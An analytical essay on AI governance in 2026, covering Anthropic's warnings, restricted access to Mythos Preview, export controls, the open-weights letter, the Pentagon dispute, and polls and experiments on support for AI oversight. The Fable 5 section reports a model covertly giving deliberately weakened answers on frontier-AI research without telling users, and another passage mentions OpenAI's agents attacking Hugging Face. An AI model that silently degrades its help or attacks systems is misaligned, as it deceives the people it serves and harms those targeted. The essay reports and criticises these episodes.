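Anthropic uses the same rivalry to argue for a restriction. Amodei wants to keep advanced American chips out of China, and in January 2026 he compared selling them there to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He thinks export controls can preserve enough of a lead for American companies to slow down safely. He also wants some cooperation with China, and in November he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far less than an agreement on the pace of AI development, but it suggests that competition hasn't ruled out all coordination.

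### A company that warns about its own product

The journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark about Anthropic's comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons. If American law doesn't let private companies build nuclear weapons, Thompson asked, why should it let them build AI for profit? Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide how to govern such factories. This explains why a simple ban wouldn't suit AI, but Clark didn't explain why Anthropic should be building it while society decides.

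Anthropic knows more than most outsiders about what its models can do, so its warnings are informative. But it also sells those models, and warning that they are dangerously powerful is close to advertising their power. Listeners can't easily tell how much of a warning is information and how much is promotion. Critics disagree about whether the warnings help the company. Sacks says that fear serves Anthropic's strategy, whereas Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and data centres, which would hurt the whole industry.

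People can also judge a company by its conduct. Karpf pointed out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold its shares to the public, critics published a statement that called the company "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the statement and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, in *AISN #86* (2026). The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development.

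The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They could agree on one sentence about Anthropic without agreeing on whether its warnings are true. A safety researcher may think that Anthropic is right about the danger and is adding to it. Someone who wants faster progress may take the same inconsistency as a sign that the company doesn't believe its own warnings. The fact that Anthropic made the commitments and then dropped them is better evidence than either inference.

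In its defence, Anthropic argues that a careful company at the front can pull the others towards better practices. Amodei wrote in November that the company had given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He admitted that the company's influence is greatest when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Outsiders have no good way to check which effect is larger, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

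None of this is evidence about whether the danger is real, just as a tobacco executive's smoking would not have disproved the link with cancer. Listeners who distrust Anthropic could turn to people with nothing to sell. Jacob Coxon seemed to be one when he resigned as a researcher at the company in September 2026, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Elon Musk called the resignation part of a "psy op" before broadly agreeing about the risk, Legum reported. Sacks suggested that it was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). If listeners dismiss current employees as selling fear and former employees as part of a plot, they will discount a warning from anyone who has worked at Anthropic.

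## The charge of hoarding: who gets the strongest models

A law that requires testing before release binds the company that built the model, but when a company chooses to withhold a model, its staff and anyone else it picks can still use it. The hoarding charge starts from this unequal access. It is harder to answer than the capture charge because half of it is usually true. The developer does keep something that others can't have, and the dispute is over whether safety is the real reason.

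Unequal access matters more for AI than for most products because a model that writes software can help its owner build the next model, so a few months of sole use could lengthen the owner's lead. An honest developer and a greedy one would behave much alike at first, since both would announce a danger and give the model to a few trusted customers. Outsiders learn more from the company's later behavior, such as whether it widens access once it has safeguards and whether it restricts dangerous uses or competitors.

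OpenAI set the precedent with GPT-2. In February 2019 it published only a small version, then released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. It reported at that point that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers at Brown University had built and published a model of the same size. The lack of clear misuse could mean that the delay had worked or that it had never been necessary.

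### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that only the most skilled people could still beat the model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before other companies released similar models. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, says Anthropic expected many rivals to have such a model within 6 to 12 months.

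Eleven partners got access, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. So did more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The choice made sense if the aim was to protect widely used software, since the partners write a lot of it. But most were also very rich companies, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic or agreed to.

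Some people without access accepted the restriction. The software developer Simon Willison wrote, "I can live with that," because he found the security risks credible (Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get the model but limiting it was right for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

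In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. His complaint about the missing details is fair, but his claim about the model is harder to accept, because the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. That result doesn't refute him outright, though, because carrying out an attack is a different skill from finding a flaw.

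Foreign banks had a more practical complaint. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) reported that several American banks had the model by late April while European ones were still waiting. In a report carried by Euronext, a British government adviser called UK banks' lack of access a wake-up call. These banks had to defend against the same future attackers as JPMorganChase, but they depended on a foreign company to let them prepare.

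The White House also held the model back, and for at least part of the spring Anthropic wanted to share it more widely than the government did. At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". On 2 June, after further talks with the government, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare.

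### Fable 5's hidden limit

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class model for the general public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that classifiers, programs that sort requests, picked out risky questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered those questions instead, and the user saw a notice when this happened. Anthropic said that at least 95 per cent of sessions ran entirely on Fable.

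Fable had another limit, which it applied without notifying users. When someone asked for help building frontier AI, such as the infrastructure for training large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic had disclosed this, but in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies had used safety hype to excuse monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that medical researchers would lose help with the AI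 side of their work. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who said it felt as if Anthropic was telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research".

Anthropic gave way on 10 June, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and the company apologised. Fable would now refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and tell the user in both cases.

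The reversal ended the secrecy but kept the limit on help with frontier AI. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, still objected, and asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing products. The hoarding charge fits this limit better than it fits the restriction on Mythos, because the limit hinders Anthropic's competitors, whatever the company intended. Blocking help with cyberattacks protects the public and does little for Anthropic's market share.

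Anthropic said the limit avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of use. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more unequal. If AI-assisted research is dangerous, a rule that exempts the leading company leaves much of the danger in place. Anthropic could answer that it takes more care than others would, but people who already distrust the company have no reason to believe that.

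On 12 June the export control directive put Anthropic in its critics' position. The company couldn't enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It protested that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the capability that worried the government. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter saying the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, according to the security company Fluid Attacks. Mythos 5 at first returned only for a group of American organisations.

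### The open-weights letter

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter Scott criticised, appeared on 24 July, signed by 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen's venture capital firm. They were responding to reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. The signatories made a general version of the hoarding charge when they warned that closed models leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people can find faults in a model they can inspect.

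OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and its critics took that as an admission of guilt. Sacks wrote, "They won't stop until they kneecap open source." The investor Bill Gurley said open weights competed with Anthropic's business strategy, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

Amodei answered three days after the letter, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that stopping American businesses from using open models would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He already supported chip controls, and he also wanted the government to act against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He wanted mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models, with an exemption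 for less capable ones.

He agreed with much of the letter but rejected two of its assumptions: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He argued that testing should settle such questions.

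For some models, a testing rule could have the same effect as a ban. A company that sells access to its model can add a filter after the model fails a test and keep the filter in place, but users can often strip the filter from an open-weight model. The same test could therefore be much harder for an open-weight model to pass. Amodei thought new training methods might reduce this difference.

Supporters of open weights had a recent example in their favour. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with closed frontier models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked its requests. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Badly aimed safeguards can therefore hinder defenders, though a developer could reduce this problem by verifying defenders in advance. The example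 doesn't show that open weights would help defenders more than attackers overall.

Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, while Anthropic earns its revenue from models that only it controls, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic also had a particular grievance, because the White House had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Fable to build an open-weight model, Kimi K3. But OpenAI signed even though it also sells mostly closed models, so a company's business doesn't fully predict its position.

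### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude, but the two disagreed over limits on that use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that limits the use of a company's products in government work. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to hold to the same two limits, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

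Trump officials still wanted Anthropic's best model, Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that in April they were negotiating for the model while trying to blacklist the company. By the end of the month, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the blacklist.

In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith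 Freehills Kramer.

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Amodei considers closed models safer for nearly the same reason, since their developer can still change or withdraw them. A general who depends on a model has good reason to worry about that power, and Fable's hidden limit had shown in June that a developer could weaken a model's answers without telling the user. But that worry doesn't justify punishing a company for the uses it refuses to support, since the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

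### What the delay gave defenders

The clearest benefits went to organisations that could fix their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. The figure is from Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). By October Anthropic was claiming at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). It had surveyed only some of its partners, so it thought the true number was higher. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's count or see how many of the flaws the partners have fixed.

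They can check more of the work on open-source software, for which Anthropic publishes a dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argued that the project had failed, noting that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared that analysis with the dashboard and found a higher count of fixes.

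| Open-source flaws, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger | 217 |

Even on the higher count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Many reports also turned out to be wrong or minor. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had analysed 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and six described minor ones.

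VulnCheck also counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, which it took as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time, since attackers should find little use for a flaw that has already been fixed. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has its own interest in the comparison.

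The head start was therefore real, but it helped large companies with security engineers more than it helped volunteers. Nobody can know how many attacks it prevented, because there is no way to observe what would have followed an open release in April.

### How far access widened

The public waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. By October security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access with fewer safeguards. In one test on Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest level still blocked 46 of 50 tasks, while the middle level blocked none. In November vetted security teams and life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2, and anyone could use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The price of Mythos had fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text).

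A company that used safety as an excuse to keep the benefits for itself and its partners would have had little reason to do this so quickly. The full hoarding charge is therefore a weak account of Mythos. A narrower charge holds, because Anthropic still decides who qualifies and keeps its strongest tools for its own research. Commercial motives may also have affected the timing. Anthropic released Fable about a week after confidentially filing to go public, although it credited better safeguards for the release.

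### Secrecy, restriction and the wider public

Fable 5 launched with disclosed limits on cybersecurity and biology and a hidden limit on AI research, which allows a rough comparison of reactions to restriction and to secrecy. The hidden limit drew most of the anger, and Anthropic stopped hiding it within about a day. Ball objected to the concealment, calling it "shockingly hostile" to reduce performance without telling the user.

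The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the hidden limit was also the one that affected the critics' own work and Anthropic's competitors. Howard's objection would apply equally to a visible limit. Secrecy probably made the reaction worse, but measuring by how much would require an experiment that showed people the same restriction with and without a notice.

These reactions are also weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The critics Goldman quotes are AI researchers and policy experts, and the people who complained about Mythos mostly worked in security or banking, so they had something to lose. Almost no one else would have noticed a limit on 0.03 per cent of traffic, and reactance theory gives little reason to expect anger from people who never wanted to train a frontier model. Withholding a medical or educational tool might anger far more of the public.

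The charge could still reach those people later. Campaigners had been calling SOPA and the bills before it censorship for more than a year before millions of people took up the argument. Anthropic's critics in 2026 included prominent researchers, investors and a former White House official, who already had large audiences.

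## What polls and experiments show about support for AI oversight

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want more AI oversight. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65 per cent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. But people who think this don't necessarily support any particular rule. When pollsters describe a specific rule, support can rise or fall by tens of percentage points depending on the alternative they offer and the objections they mention.

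### Eight versions of one question

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute, an American think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording, including any case against oversight that respondents read.

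| Oversight option | For | Against | Case against oversight in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, instead of no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Slower innovation; too much government control over AI development |
| A focus on safety review, instead of on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | American companies need to stay ahead of foreign competitors |
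| Formal review like that for new drugs, instead of light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Red tape; slower innovation |
| Required review, instead of voluntary review | 65% | 22% | None |
| Formal review before release | 65% | 19% | Red tape; slower innovation; too much official control over which products reach the public |
| Government-led standards, instead of company-led ones | 62% | 24% | Companies understand the technology best |
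| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Too much government influence over private companies; slower AI development |

The institute says that most of its policy questions set each option against its "strongest objection". Two of these eight contain no objection, and the others mostly mention red tape, slower innovation and government control. None includes the claim that an AI company might want the rules for its own gain, or that restrictions could leave the best models in a few hands. The survey therefore can't show whether the majority would still hold after people read either claim. It offers some evidence about a mild form of the control complaint, since 65 per cent still supported formal review after reading that officials might get too much say over which products reach the public.

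The highest figure comes from the most lopsided question. Respondents could choose either standards that would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control, or leaving AI systems unregulated and holding users responsible for any illegal activity. Few people would choose the second option without hearing a reason to, and the question included none.

The eight questions describe different policies, so the 19-point range can't be attributed to framing alone. The least popular option was government testing for national security risks, which the Trump administration was already doing with the companies' agreement. Sixty-five per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats supported it, the reverse of the usual pattern on regulation. Some Democrats may have objected to who was doing the testing. But the sample included only about 350 people from each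 party, so the gap could also be due to chance.

Changing the alternative to a ban affected support more than changing the objections did. When respondents chose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. When the data centres came with AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent chose the guardrails. Support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI fell even further, from 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation to 21 per cent when it was guardrails.

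This can happen without anyone changing their mind, because a voter who likes guardrails best and a ban second will choose the ban when guardrails aren't on offer. Opposing campaigners could therefore truthfully report either that most voters would ban local data centres or that most wouldn't. The guardrails in the data-centre question could also include retraining for workers, so some of the 47 per cent may have cared more about jobs than about safety.

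The institute's most impressive results are probably its least reliable. Between 82 and 86 per cent of people agreed with each of three statements, the most popular being that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". None of the three mentioned a drawback, and one combined two claims, that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. People also tend to agree with statements in polls, especially on subjects they haven't thought much about. The institute could have estimated this bias by showing half the sample the opposite statements, but it didn't. The bias can't account for the whole majority, though, because at least 62 per cent also chose oversight in the questions where they had to pick between two policies.

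### The rival polls on SB 1047

Pollsters got far more contradictory results in 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047. Three polls of the state's voters show that support for a single bill can depend heavily on how it is described.

| Poll, 2024 | Support | Oppose | Opponents' case | Supporters' case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | 59% | 20% | Fear-mongering; red tape; companies leaving; harm to small and open-source developers | Cyberattacks and biological weapons |
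| Bold Decision for the California Chamber of Commerce, August | 28% | 46% | Heavy fines for small start-ups; state bureaucrats; companies and jobs leaving | None |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September | 62% | 25% | Power concentrated within the AI industry; harm to open-source AI | Cyberattacks and biological weapons |

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the full text of the Chamber's question. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The question left out the purpose of SB 1047, but respondents then read that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats".

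The question also misdescribed who would have to comply. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million to train a model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording about penalties came from the bill. Even after this introduction, opponents of the bill were not a majority, because 26 per cent of respondents chose "neutral".

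The institute's July question was more balanced. It included opponents' claims that the bill's supporters were "fear mongering" and that small and open-source developers would suffer most (AI Policy Institute, 2024). Sacks made similar claims about Anthropic a year later. In the *SB 1047 Survey* (AI Policy Institute, 2024), 71 per cent of Democrats, 51 per cent of independents and 44 per cent of Republicans still supported the bill. But the question began with a statement that the bill would make developers conduct safety tests and hold them liable for catastrophes if they hadn't taken "appropriate precautions", which makes opposing it sound careless.

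Support in the institute's later August polls was 65 and then 70 per cent. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, had commissioned a poll in May that found 77 per cent in favour. Groups on both sides got the results they wanted. Wording probably explains most of the 31-point gap between the institute's July figure and the Chamber's, since the Chamber's respondents heard only one side. It may not explain the whole gap, because the polls also used different samples and answer options.

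The September poll was an attempt to settle the matter, and Ball, who opposed the bill, wrote the questions with the AI Policy Institute's director, Daniel Colson. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 per cent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill after reading that it might centralise power within the AI industry. When the poll set out both sides' arguments at greater length, 54 per cent agreed more with supporters and 28 per cent with opponents. When it also named prominent people on each side, such as Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, those figures were 48 and 33 per cent.

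The lead shrank from 37 points to 15 as people learned more about the opposition, although asking what people "agree more with" is different from asking what they "support". Another question, closer to the hoarding charge, asked voters to choose which of two things worried them more. Fifty-four per cent chose bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31 per cent chose the concentration of power within big technology companies and closed models.

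### Who pays for the polls

The AI Policy Institute says on its website that it was founded partly to "gauge and shape public opinion" on AI. That aim gives it a reason to choose questions that favour its position and to publicise the most favourable results. It usually publishes its full question wording, so this is fairly easy to check. The Chamber released its full results only after a newsletter had reported the headline figure.

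Pollsters without an obvious stake also find support for regulation, but some of their results are harder to reconcile with the institute's. Verasight, a commercial polling company, surveyed 2,840 registered voters for *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026). Fifty-seven per cent wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, 34 per cent wanted some regulation and 9 per cent wanted minimal regulation. But when asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43 per cent said the companies, 28 per cent the government and 26 per cent an independent body.

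The institute had found that voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. That result and Verasight's could both be accurate. A person can think that a carmaker is responsible for building safe cars and still want the government to write the safety standards. "Responsible" can also mean "to blame". Verasight also offered an independent body as an option, which probably attracted some people who would otherwise have chosen the government. The 43 per cent is poor evidence that the public trusts AI companies to regulate themselves, because the same respondents supported regulation.

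Whether partisan differences are "negligible", as the institute claims, also depends on the subject. Fox News (2026) reported a May poll of 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. The institute's gentler question about "shared safety standards" drew support from 55 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans.

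That question included one of the institute's more detailed opposing arguments. Opponents warned that agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies and slow progress while China carried on without restrictions. Overall support was 55 per cent, lower than for any of the eight questions about federal oversight. This is a reason to doubt that the other majorities would have been as large if opponents had made a more specific accusation than red tape, although international agreements may just be less popular than domestic rules.

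For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, nationally and in six states. The survey was for the Institute for Family Studies, a group that has campaigned against preemption. Respondents rated real statements by well-known people without seeing their names. Thirty-five per cent agreed with Sacks's statement that the country should help its AI companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way", and 21 per cent disagreed. Thirty-two per cent agreed with Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 per cent disagreed.

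A statement by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, did better than both, with 44 per cent agreeing that AI is working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helping to install "a rich and powerful elite". This is also an anti-control message, but Hawley aimed it at AI and the people who profit from it, and it would support stricter rules. Since the statements differ in length, tone and subject, the ratings can't show which part of Hawley's message people liked. They do suggest that supporters of regulation can also appeal to resentment of powerful people.

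### When stricter rules might help China

Polls can exaggerate support for a rule if they don't mention any drawback, so a few pollsters have mentioned one. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, an American polling company. A majority preferred stricter rules on AI even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

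In March 2025, the company had asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question about rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. A majority of each party's supporters chose the stricter rules. The same voters mostly wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI and to slow China's progress, so they would probably have preferred a policy that promised both safety and American leadership in AI.

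These answers are better evidence than agreement with a statement that involves no trade-off, but the trade-off was still hypothetical, and respondents lost nothing by accepting that America might fall behind. "China" may also mean different things to different people, from a commercial rival selling cheaper chatbots to an enemy with better weapons. A politician opposing a real bill would repeatedly emphasize the most frightening meaning.

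The AI Policy Institute also asked people which of two AI policy goals they put first. Seventy-one per cent chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage, and 17 per cent chose giving developers "the freedom to innovate" and bring AI's benefits to the public. The question set developers' freedom against national security, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to losing a freedom of their own.

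### A choice between imaginary rules

A conjoint experiment gets round some of these problems by making people choose between whole policies instead of judging one at a time. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of proposed AI regulations, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal had three features:

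- its aim was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it
- it would apply at either the national or the international level

A computer set these features at random, so a proposal aimed at safety was as likely as one aimed at innovation to come from a government or to apply internationally. If people chose the safety proposals more often, the aim itself must have been the reason. The method also avoids agreement bias, since nobody can agree with both proposals in a pair.

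People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44 per cent, a gap of about 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal roughly 60 per cent of the time. That is a clear preference, but far weaker than the 78 to 8 result in the AI Policy Institute's most lopsided question.

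The preference for governments over firms was about a quarter as large as the preference for safety. It appeared in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by firms. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and fell just short of statistical significance in China. Whether people were on the political left or right made no clear difference to their choices.

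The experiment gives good evidence that people in several countries value safety when they have to weigh it against innovation. Before each set of choices, participants read a short, balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in that area, but the account didn't cover arguments for or against regulation. The only stated downside of the proposals was less innovation. The phrase "people's safety against AI harms" is also appealing and doesn't specify any test or limit. Since the proposals concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, the results may not apply to a rule on releasing frontier models.

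### Experiments with favourable and unfavourable messages

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to read good or bad news about AI and then asked what they thought of regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran one with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could save energy, for instance by running buildings more efficiently, others read about AI's electricity use and the resulting emissions, and a control group read neither. The researchers also varied whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

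The researchers measured beliefs and policy views on scales from −100 to 100. The positive message raised people's belief that AI would help the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. The messages had much smaller effects on support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies. The negative message raised support by 5.4 points, and the positive one lowered it by 4.2, a drop they couldn't distinguish from chance.

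Even the 5.4-point rise was barely statistically significant. The researchers used a one-sided test, which is legitimate because they had predicted the direction in advance, but the result would have narrowly missed significance on the more common two-sided test. In expectancy-value terms, the messages changed how people rated AI on one consideration, which apparently carried little weight in their views on regulation. It hardly mattered who delivered the message. This doesn't contradict Druckman's finding about credible sources, because scientists and journalists are both more credible on this subject than Jerry Springer was on government aid.

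In an American experiment in May 2024, people read a longer message, a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, covering jobs, healthcare, education and public safety. A control group read only a definition. The article about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits raised support for development by 0.24 but didn't reduce support for regulation.

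People can evidently become more enthusiastic about AI without wanting the government to leave it alone. This suggests that praising AI may not be enough for opponents of oversight, and that they need to argue against the rules themselves. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but had no equivalent check for the control group. The remaining readers may therefore have been more attentive than the control group to begin with, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

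Longer messages seem to have more effect. In an earlier experiment with single-sentence messages, 58 per cent of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 59 per cent after a positive one and 55 per cent after a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". But a 400-word article contains many separate claims, so nobody can tell which of them caused the effect.

### Why AI had not polarised voters

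Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked why politicians had given AI so little attention. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, while others read no statement.

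Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they gave it more attention than most voters give a speech.

The statements didn't make people more willing to act. In the control group, 45 per cent said they would sign one of three online petitions about AI. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered that share by about 3 percentage points, and the pessimistic one had no clear effect. Only about 3 per cent of the whole sample went on to sign.

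Battiston and colleagues also found that the statements mostly influenced people who had started with the opposite view. Optimistic statements reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and pessimistic ones increased worry about jobs mainly among optimists. This moved people towards the middle, so a party that hopes to win votes by dividing the public would gain little from such statements. That may help to explain why politicians stayed quiet.

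When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views. With about 750 people per group, they had a fairly good chance of detecting the original 6.7-point effect but would probably have missed one half that size. The statements were about jobs. The researchers finished collecting the main data in 2024, and by the summer of 2026 leading politicians and investors were accusing AI companies by name, so people may now have firmer and more partisan opinions than the respondents did.

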